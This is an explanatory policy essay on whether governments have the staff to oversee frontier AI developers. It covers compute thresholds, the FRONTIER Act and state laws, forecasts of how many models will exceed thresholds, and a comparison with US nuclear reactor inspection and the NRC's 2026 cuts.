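# Regulatory monitoring capacity and the number of frontier AI developers

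## Why the number of developers matters to a regulator

Regulatory monitoring capacity is the qualified staff, money, technical tools, and legal access to documents and premises that a government agency has for checking what firms do. In AI policy, the term comes up mostly in discussions of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training at that level costs so much that few companies attempt it. Since 2023, a number of writers have argued that because there are so few frontier developers, officials could watch them closely, roughly as they watch nuclear plants and the largest banks, whereas nobody could watch hundreds of firms that way. Critics usually object that other people adapt the models, build products on them and sometimes download them, and that a regulator whose staff all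 work on five developers would see little of this.

Much of the discussion goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier developers, gain the legal power to see what those developers are doing, and enforce the standards through a supervisory authority or licences. As a first approximation, they suggested identifying these developers by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Their example was 10²⁶ FLOP, which they estimated would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, firms that the regime might cover.

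### What the staff would do

Under a licensing rule, a firm may not develop or release a product without official permission. Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring permission at both points, because a check at release comes too late if the model has already been stolen or if the developer only uses it internally. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) turns the idea into a procedure modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. Before training, the developer submits the model's details, a timeline, a forecast of its capabilities, and its safety and security measures, and the regulator grants or refuses authorisation. The regulator monitors training, during which the two sides write down the requirements the finished model must meet and the experiments that would show it meets them. The developer then runs the experiments and officials check the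 results. A model that passes receives a document stating the conditions of its legal use, along with duties that continue after release. Each of these steps requires government staff who can follow the technical detail.

Such officials may have to read a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. In the example the paper sketches, the developer sets out to show that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside experts who tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a forecast of what later improvements could add. A reviewer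 has to decide whether the claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, and then whether the evidence supports them, repeating some of the tests. Buhl and colleagues concede that such review is subjective and expensive, and they note that critics of safety cases in other industries think the documents give false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review.

In an inspection, officials collect evidence themselves. Anderljung and colleagues list powers to request information, investigate on site and require audits. At an AI company, an inspector would mostly read test records and internal risk assessments, question staff, and rerun evaluations with surprising results.

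In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervision as the power to obtain non-public information outside any formal investigation, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Officials receive regular reports, observe internal meetings and interview employees at any level. They may respond by giving informal advice, demanding changes, delaying a launch or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. Bennett, in an essay on the web forum LessWrong, adds that officials keep monitoring between examinations and give one company sustained attention until they understand it in depth. Bank regulators assign dedicated teams whose members stay with one firm for years. The US nuclear regulator uses resident inspectors with offices at the plant, though Bennett regards physical presence as just one possible feature of supervision.

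After an incident, staff also have to find out what happened and whether the developer's earlier assurances still hold. Anderljung and colleagues discuss this work briefly. They mention a duty to report accidents above some level of severity, and they want developers to repeat a light risk assessment of released models at regular intervals, such as every three months. They do not estimate how many officials it would take to read the reports and investigate.

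All of this requires standards to judge by, test methods, software to run the tests, and research to keep them current. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the standards were at an early stage and that nobody had a comprehensive set of evaluation methods for dangerous capabilities.

### What makes the work grow

Only part of this work grows with the number of firms. A rough formula keeps the parts separate:

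W = F + aN + bM + cI

Here W is the regulator's yearly workload in staff-years, N is the number of developers, M is the number of models to review that year, and I is the number of incidents to investigate. The coefficients a, b and c are the staff-years needed per developer, per model and per incident. F is the work a regulator must do even if it oversees only one developer.

Supervision belongs under aN, the term that grows with the number of developers, because each company has its own management, records and habits. Inspections of company-wide matters such as protection against theft also belong there, as do reviews of a developer's safety framework, which Buhl and colleagues define as a policy for the whole organisation. Safety case reviews and licences for particular models belong under bM, the term that grows with the number of models, because each covers one system. Buhl and colleagues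 also want developers to update a safety case when a model changes significantly or when somebody finds a new way around its safeguards, so M should include major revisions. F, the fixed term, consists mostly of standards, research and test tools. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen costs about as much to devise for three developers as for thirty, although it will need replacing as models improve.

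A small N therefore does not guarantee a small workload. Five developers that each release four models a year create twenty reviews, the same number as twenty developers that release one each. Incidents probably depend more on how many people use a model, and for what, than on how many companies train models. F stays the same when a developer leaves the market, so if firms pay for their own oversight through a user fee, fewer firms share that fixed cost. The coefficients also vary, because a company takes longer to understand when it doubles in size, as does a model that people can put to many more uses.

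The division of work between the two terms also depends on whether the law regulates developers or models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that a US statute cover large AI developers as business entities, rather than individual models or uses, as American law already does in insurance and financial services. Under such a statute, most of the work would fall under aN, the developer term. Salvador's procedure requires certification for every model above a compute threshold, so the work falls under bM, the model term. Salvador lists the small size of "the pool of models to regulate", rather than the number of firms, among the features of the industry that favour the scheme.

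### The argument and its premises

Put together from its sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. The most capable models may pose severe risks that regulators cannot deal with at the point of use alone, so officials need to see into development.
2. Nobody can yet write precise rules that would make development safe, so officials must judge each developer's practices on their merits.
3. Such judgement takes expert staff who know the firm, and a government can hire only so many of them.
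4. Frontier training costs so much that only a handful of firms do it.
5. Therefore a government can hire enough staff to oversee all frontier developers closely.

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for premise 1. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, during training or after release; users find ways around the safeguards on released models; and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. But the third is also the main reason to doubt that overseeing developers will be enough.

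Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence of premise 2 in their work on choosing between principles and rules. A rule might name the test that a model has to pass, while a principle might require only that the developer keep risks to the public acceptably low. Principles adapt better when a regulator is unsure what behaviour would serve its purpose, but they give firms less certainty and cost more to enforce. *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with principles, closely overseeing how developers comply with them, urgently building regulatory capacity, and moving towards rules over time. If that is right, oversight costs most per firm in the early years, when a regulator also has the fewest experienced people.

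Researchers agree on the scarcity of staff in premise 3. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise risks regulatory capture, a drift towards serving the firms it oversees. Buhl and colleagues describe the need for a capable review body as a core lesson from industries that already use safety cases, and they expect that governments may have to pay above their usual salaries to staff one. Wills is somewhat more hopeful because governments, though they often will not match industry pay, can offer talented people public service and real decision-making authority. Without a figure for the staff needed to monitor each firm, however, we cannot tell whether a regulator's capacity would run out at ten developers or at sixty.

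Premise 4 matters most here, and it was put forward with less confidence than later use of it might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues list it among their uncertainties, writing that their regime partly relies on the assumption that highly capable models will continue to require large resources. If frontier models came within reach of "millions of actors rather than a handful", they would expect the best approach to change considerably, perhaps towards regulating use and defending against misuse. Buhl and colleagues make "few covered developers" an explicit condition, but only for preferring safety cases to specific rules. They reason that with few developers, the total cost of compliance stays limited, enforcement costs the regulator less, and review is likely to be quicker and more thorough. In 2024 they judged that the condition probably held, with a handful of relatively well-resourced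 companies at the frontier, but left open whether it would last.

Salvador reports that the largest investment in training a single model rose from about $600,000 in 2017 to over $100 million by 2024, and would reach a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues. Rising costs keep the frontier small. But Anderljung and colleagues note that algorithms are also improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. They suggest that a compute threshold could fall over time to allow for this. If a regulator lowers its threshold, more firms will be above it; otherwise its list will stay short while equally dangerous models appear below the threshold. So premise 4 may well stay true of developers at the moving frontier but become false of developers whose models reach any fixed level of danger.

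Not every argument for supervision depends on the number of firms. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) sets three tests for when governments should use supervision: no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could in fact achieve it. He thinks frontier AI passes. The number of firms would matter only to the last test, if at all. Bennett's case for dedicated, continuous attention depends on it much more directly. Such attention is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms. More firms would push a regulator towards tiers, with close supervision for some developers and lighter treatment for the rest.

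### Cheaper, better, enough

The claim that a handful of firms is feasible to oversee may mean that overseeing fewer firms costs less, that officials oversee firms better when there are fewer of them, or that overseeing only a few firms is enough. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

The formula implies that monitoring a few firms costs less than monitoring many, as long as aN, the part of the cost that grows with the number of firms, is a large share of the total. Evidence that regulators' costs depend instead on the number of models, the number of incidents or the size of firms would count against this claim.

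The claim that officials monitor firms better when there are fewer of them depends on what staff notice and what they then do. Knowing a firm for a long time should help staff recognise a bad explanation, but it may also make them deferential. Wills thinks this danger is particularly acute where firms can offer much higher salaries. Evidence that dedicated staff repeatedly missed or excused serious failings at a company they knew well would count against the claim.

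The argument's premises concern only the developers, so it does not follow that watching a few firms is enough. If a model satisfied its developer's overseers and then caused serious harm because other people altered or misused it, that would be evidence that watching those firms is not enough.

The history of one early model shows who these other people are. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMa, a language model, and gave its weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves) to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. In practice, LLaMa had become an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In March researchers at Stanford University trained it further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600, in an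 attempt to recreate ChatGPT. This made them fine-tuners, people who train an existing model further to change its behaviour. They soon took their version, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for reproducing it remained public. A business that used Alpaca in its customer service would have been a deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its products or operations. Someone running it on a home computer would have been an open-weight user, and neither Meta nor Stanford could have seen what they did with it.

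In January, a supervisory team at Meta could have asked who would receive the weights and on what security terms, and it might have prevented the leak. After the first week, it could have done little. The episode is evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model, but not of harm, because Alpaca itself was not very dangerous and later research suggested that its method fails to match the larger model it imitates.

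Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers could get around a compute threshold if one trained a model to just below it and published the weights, and another continued the training past it. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements on publishing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, these requirements would extend down to models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and so presumably to many companies that are not counted among the few frontier developers.

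## How many developers AI laws cover

Legislators largely decide how many developers a regulator will have to monitor when they define which companies an AI law covers. Recent American laws and bills mostly combine a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a test of the company's revenue or spending. The compute threshold identifies companies whose models might be dangerous, and the revenue or spending test exempts small companies from the heavier duties.

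### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The incident notices and risk summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes.

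New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act adopts California's two thresholds and requires similar frameworks and incident reports, but a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee large developers. Neither state's law sets a minimum number of staff for this oversight. The Illinois legislature passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

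Other bills have set similar thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 also started at 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which uses cost instead of FLOP. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a system in its first year on the market, when officials know least about it.

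### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) has the most detailed scheme. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also take on the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties that start here |
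|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; summarise risks from internal use every three months; register and pay a fee |
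| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Retain a government-licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on its models without selling anything would therefore stay in the lowest tier, which requires no framework, audit or registration, even though the bill elsewhere treats internal use of a model as a possible cause of catastrophe. The revenue threshold is low, at $50 million over three years, so this gap would matter only for a developer that delayed selling products.

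The bill also counts the compute of both the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A great many fine-tuners could enter the bottom tier if a company must include the compute used to train a model that it downloads and alters, but hardly any would if it counts only its own. The number of frontier developers in the legal sense therefore depends heavily on which reading regulators or courts adopt.

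Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue regulations on the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also have to review every incident report developers submit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

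The summary gives no staff numbers or budget for the office. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, mentions $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that sum appears to come from a draft the sponsors released in June. The House bill sets developers' fees to offset only the cost of running the registry, so taxpayers would still pay for reviewing incidents, licensing verifiers and writing rules.

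In a normal year, the office's reading would include at least seven documents about each very large developer: four summaries of internal risk, one compliance audit and at least two verifier's reports. There would be at least 42 documents for six such developers and 420 for sixty. A small staff could read 42 documents carefully but would probably have to sample from 420. Reading these documents would still fall far short of the supervision that Wills and Bennett describe, in which officials attend meetings and interview employees. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers do most of the work that grows with the number of developers.

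The bill's supporters seldom cite a shortage of inspectors as a reason it covers so few companies. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin praises it for focusing on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and for sparing startups red tape. A law kept narrow for that reason can still leave its regulator understaffed.

The bill had not become law by December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no further action up to early September. Vedomosti reported in November that Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, convenes on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced. Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)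 cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The original would have barred states from placing new obligations of this kind on developers. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text when that article appeared ten days later.

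### Which companies would qualify

No official federal list of these companies exists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would publish a register of large developers, but registration would not start until a year after enactment.

For now, the best public evidence on who has crossed a compute threshold comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers used. Its list, which ends with releases from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Only two have estimates above the American threshold of 10²⁶. These are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch labels speculative. Epoch gives no figure for several of the strongest OpenAI and Google models of the time.

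Google and Meta would easily meet the financial thresholds for the top tier, since affiliates' revenue counts. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably would too. If all four have also trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, as seems likely, they would be very large developers, and xAI and Microsoft might qualify too. That makes four to six firms, which fits Franklin's "handful".

Outsiders cannot be much more exact, because developers publish little about their training runs. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also could not rule out that another 22 models exceeded the threshold. A regulator that relied on public information would have the same problem,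 so it needs the legal power to ask for compute figures, including from companies that claim to fall just below the threshold.

### Two forecasts of the number of models

Even if only a handful of companies qualify today, a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP may cover many more as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the 90% interval is 45 to 148.

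They start from the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. That figure averages two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a choice they admit is subjective. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.

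The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning found a stable pattern, which one can write as

S(m) = (m / m_max)^k

where S(m) is the share of the year's training compute that went into models of size m or smaller, m_max is the size of the largest model, and k lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Size here means training compute. With k equal to 1, models at least a tenth as large as the biggest take 90% of the compute, which is what happened in 2023, when the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra.

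To turn compute into a number of models, one also needs to know how large the biggest training run is compared with all the others. Call its share of the year's training compute s. When k equals 1, a little calculus gives a simplified version of the forecast:

number of models larger than m ≈ (1/s) × ln(m_max / m)

If s is 20%, about 12 models a year exceed the threshold when the largest run is ten times the threshold, and about 23 do when it is a hundred times the threshold. Because the largest run keeps growing, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The yearly number also rises in Kumar and Manning's full simulation.

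The share s also measures how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5% allows up to twenty. Kumar and Manning drew s from the range of 5% to 50% when they tested their model on past years. For the future, they assumed that more developers would join the frontier, and cited xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Inflection is an awkward example because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, a year before the paper appeared.

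Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches higher numbers by a different route. Epoch projected the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training, and then estimated how many notable models would come out each year and how close to the largest run they would be. To be notable, a model must meet at least one criterion such as state-of-the-art performance, heavy use or a high training cost. Epoch worked through three scenarios:

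| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models a year near the largest run, 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that investors lose interest once the clusters already under construction are built, while the aggressive scenario assumes that they expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. Epoch cut its investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that its first version implied unreasonably high electricity demand in 2030.

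It is too early to judge either forecast. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning reported about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, and Epoch's list from a few months later agrees. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's database, so this agreement does not independently confirm the counts. To reach Epoch's median forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, developers would have had to release about 28 more in roughly a year and a half. The list ends too early to show whether they did.

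### Why there are fewer firms than models

The 33 models on Epoch's list come from only twelve developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five, so these three companies account for 19. Meta, Mistral, Inflection, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

That is a little under three models per developer. At the same ratio, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 would mean about 30 developers. The real number could well be lower, because the leading companies release new models every few months and the forecasts are cumulative, so they include retired models. Some of the developers will also operate only in China, beyond the practical reach of an American regulator. Even so, 30 developers would be several times the handful Franklin has in mind, and only the money tests would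 keep the upper tiers small.

However, the forecasts probably understate the number of reviews. Epoch counts each large training run once, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report whenever it substantially modified a model. The number of developers (N in the workload formula) may therefore be well below the forecasts and the number of models to review (M) above them.

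### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A regulator could keep its list short by covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Epoch's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. In the simplified formula, the ratio of the largest training run to the threshold (m_max / m) stays at ten, so the count changes only if the industry becomes more or less concentrated.

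But a model would not stay covered for long. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. A model that set the compute record in January 2027 would no longer count as a frontier model by the middle of 2028, though millions of people might still be using it. The rule would also be awkward to apply, because a developer's duties would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor has strong reasons to keep secret.

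The FRONTIER Act's threshold is fixed, but the Under Secretary would review it at least every two years and could raise it with at least 180 days' notice. Under the bill, the threshold should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and algorithmic improvements are among the factors to consider. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, but the Under Secretary would have no power to lower it.

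### Covering companies instead of models

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as business entities. The law would cover a company based on a feature of the company itself, such as its total spending on AI research and development. It would apply to the company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its models and what it does with them before release.

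Basing coverage on a company's spending has practical advantages for a regulator with few staff. Companies keep accounts of their spending, and a large company would not move in and out of coverage with each release. A developer could not avoid coverage by training a model to just below a compute threshold, or by improving it with techniques that use little training compute. The number of supervised companies would stay small even if each released dozens of models.

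The proposed spending test would miss a small laboratory that found a cheap way to train a model as capable as the previous year's best. A compute threshold might miss it too, but a regulator could lower the threshold if its statute allowed that. The spending test may also catch companies that spend heavily on AI but don't build the kind the law is meant to cover, such as a maker of self-driving cars.

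The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model above the compute threshold, and their revenue and spending then determine how much it requires of them. Many of the duties in the upper tiers apply to the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would want. But a company that trained a frontier-level model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties under the Act, no matter how much it had spent.

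### When training gets cheaper

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the list of developers covered by such laws can stay short for long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to policies that depend on limiting powerful AI to a few actors. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so in time there will be too many capable actors to police. They want governments to invest instead in resilience, meaning defences that work regardless of who has the model.

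In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo gives another reason to expect frontier AI development to spread to more companies. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and regulators have relied on its cost as a bottleneck. Caputo argues that developers increasingly improve their models in other ways, such as letting them reason longer before answering. If so, companies that could never afford the largest pretraining runs may catch up, and compute thresholds will pick out the wrong developers. I am less sure that this helps small companies much, since long reasoning also takes a lot of computing power. Kumar and Manning's baseline assigns 60% of AI compute to uses other than training released models, rising to 70% from 2027.

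Supporters of narrow coverage can reply that cheaper training also helps the richest developers, who can use the savings to build more capable models. A regulator that raised its threshold as those models improved would still have only a few companies to watch, and those companies would be the first to encounter each new danger. This argument seems right but incomplete. If a new capability appeared first at a few supervised developers, officials would have perhaps a year or two to study it and warn others before it became cheap to reproduce.

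Even if this reply is right, the laws will eventually stop covering new models that only match past frontier capabilities. Suppose a model able to help someone make a biological weapon takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026, and better algorithms halve this figure every year. By 2027 a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the most it can use without coming under the American laws, and by 2029 with a quarter of that. Raising the threshold would exempt such models even sooner. People who worry mainly about unfamiliar capabilities may find this acceptable, because society will have had time to prepare for the older ones. But the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by a fixed level of harm, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that could contribute to such an incident in 2026 could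 still do so in 2029, when many more companies could afford to build it.

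## Nuclear power plants: inspectors stationed at every site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees 95 power reactors at about 54 sites, and at least two of its inspectors work at each site all year. These inspectors give a plant the kind of sustained attention that Bennett wants officials to give frontier developers. The NRC also regulates thousands of hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive materials, none of which has its own inspector.

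### How the NRC watches a plant

The present system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in 2000. It replaced an assessment system that had come to seem inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in which the agency's staff asked its commissioners to approve a cut in inspections. Inspectors now check the same seven areas of safety at every plant, including the events that could start an accident, the equipment that would limit it, emergency preparations, workers' exposure to radiation, and security.

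Resident inspectors do much of this work. They walk through the plant to check that safety equipment is lined up correctly, look for fire hazards area by area, and watch operators in the control room. They observe tests of important equipment and check whether the company has assessed the risks of taking a system out of service for maintenance. They also read plant employees' reports of problems and follow up on some to see whether the company fixed them. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, an NRC inspector is already at the site to find out why.

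The NRC has long limited each posting to seven years, so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they inspect. In June 2026 it rewrote its manual's description of the resident inspector programme to reflect changes in how it staffs sites (NRC, 2026), so the limit may have changed.

Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit for work that needs particular expertise. Until 2026, the largest of these visits was a 490-hour engineering inspection once every four years, with three 210-hour engineering inspections during the same cycle.

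Inspectors grade their findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious findings. The company must correct a green finding, but that finding alone does not lead to closer oversight. Anything worse moves the plant along a table called the Action Matrix, and so can statistics such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. As the plant moves along the table, the NRC adds inspections and involves more senior officials. If the plant reaches the last column, the NRC can keep the reactor shut.

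Even these grades depend partly on who is inspecting. The NRC's regions once differed widely in how many green findings they recorded. The gap peaked in 2013, and the agency responded with guidance and training. In 2026, its staff still considered the questions separating green findings from minor ones open to subjective interpretation.

The staff paper also contains some weak evidence that officials oversee a firm better when they are there all the time. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how well companies detect and correct their own problems. Twelve of these were white, and none of the twelve came from the special team that visited every two years to make these checks. Inspectors were more likely to notice significant failings during daily inspections or when following up particular problems. However, twelve cases are few, and the staff were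 arguing for abolishing the team visit. Resident inspectors also spend far more hours at a plant than a visiting team does, so one would expect them to find more.

### What it costs to inspect one site

Each plant receives a standard set of inspections, which the NRC calls the baseline programme. From August 2026 the NRC charges $337 for an hour of its staff's time, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That rate covers overheads as well as salaries. The NRC also estimates that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year on such work, after leave, training and general administration. With these two figures one can turn inspection hours into money and staff:

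| Baseline programme | Hours per site a year | Cost at $337 an hour | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2000 | 2,165 | $730,000 | 1.5 |
| Before the 2026 revision (two-reactor site) | 2,012 | $678,000 | 1.4 |
| After the 2026 revision | 1,245 | $420,000 | 0.8 |

The hours cover only direct inspection, not the time inspectors spend on preparation and reports. Counting all the working time of two resident inspectors brings the cost to about $1 million per site per year, excluding visits by specialists.

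Companies pay for inspections by the hour, on top of an annual fee of $5,554,000 for each operating reactor. A site with two reactors pays about $11.1 million a year in these fees, roughly 26 times the cost of its baseline inspections under the revised programme. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the firms it regulates, and the annual fee covers what the hourly charges do not. It helps pay for research, computer systems and, in 2026, construction work for an office move.

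The NRC budgeted $682 million for operating reactors in 2026, or about $7.2 million per reactor. Under the revised programme, baseline inspections at all 54 sites would cost roughly $23 million of that, while the full working time of two resident inspectors at every site would cost about $54 million. Even using the larger figure, resident inspectors account for only about 8% of the budget. Most of the rest goes on licensing, research, other inspections and running the agency. Some of that spending also grows with the number of reactors, but much of it belongs to F, the part of the workload formula that stays the same however many firms there are.

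Each reactor's fee depends on how many reactors share the annual charge. When the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status, that number rose from 94 to 95. If Palisades had stayed closed and the total charge had been the same, each of the others would have paid about $59,000 more. If only five firms shared such a charge, losing one would raise the fees of the other four by a quarter.

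### The inspection cuts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with steps from 2025 and others proposed for security, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says two resident inspectors will remain at every operating plant, and most of the savings come from reducing the hours of visiting specialists. A team averaging two or three people will do one engineering inspection a year, taking 175 hours instead of an average of 280. Inspectors will check parts of emergency planning every two years rather than annually, and do some document reviews remotely. If a company runs an emergency-planning activity centrally for all its plants, inspectors will check it once rather than at each site.

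The staff based their case mainly on the industry's record. Accident precursors, which are equipment failures or disruptions that raised the risk of a serious accident enough to meet the NRC's criteria, fell by about 60% in 25 years. Emergency shutdowns have averaged about half as many a year since 2020 as in the system's first five years, though they rose slightly towards the end of the period. Findings worse than green averaged about 70% fewer a year from 2015 than in the previous 15 years. The programme's required hours fell by only 7% over the same 25 years. The staff concluded that safety had improved much faster than oversight had shrunk, and that the NRC could inspect less without losing effectiveness.

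These figures are good evidence that the plants are safer, but weaker evidence that they need less inspection. Precursors declined while inspection hours stayed nearly constant, as one would expect if inspectors were helping to prevent them. The staff credit better maintenance and changes to the plants, and concede that nobody can calculate from these trends how many hours of inspection are enough. The staff also did not choose their aim freely, because the ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make oversight more efficient, and an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens.

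Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, is more worried about the agency's independence than about the number of inspection hours. *Trump has undermined the agency*, a CNN article by Nilsen, reports that she drew a comparison with Fukushima, the Japanese plant that melted down in 2011 after officials had in effect let its operator inspect itself. The White House now reviews the NRC's safety rules, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CNN that Trump's orders had broken the agency's independence. An NRC employee said that inspectors had found significant problems the plants missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but thought inspectors would overlook more. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, did not object to a reduction in itself, provided the agency checks afterwards whether it was right.

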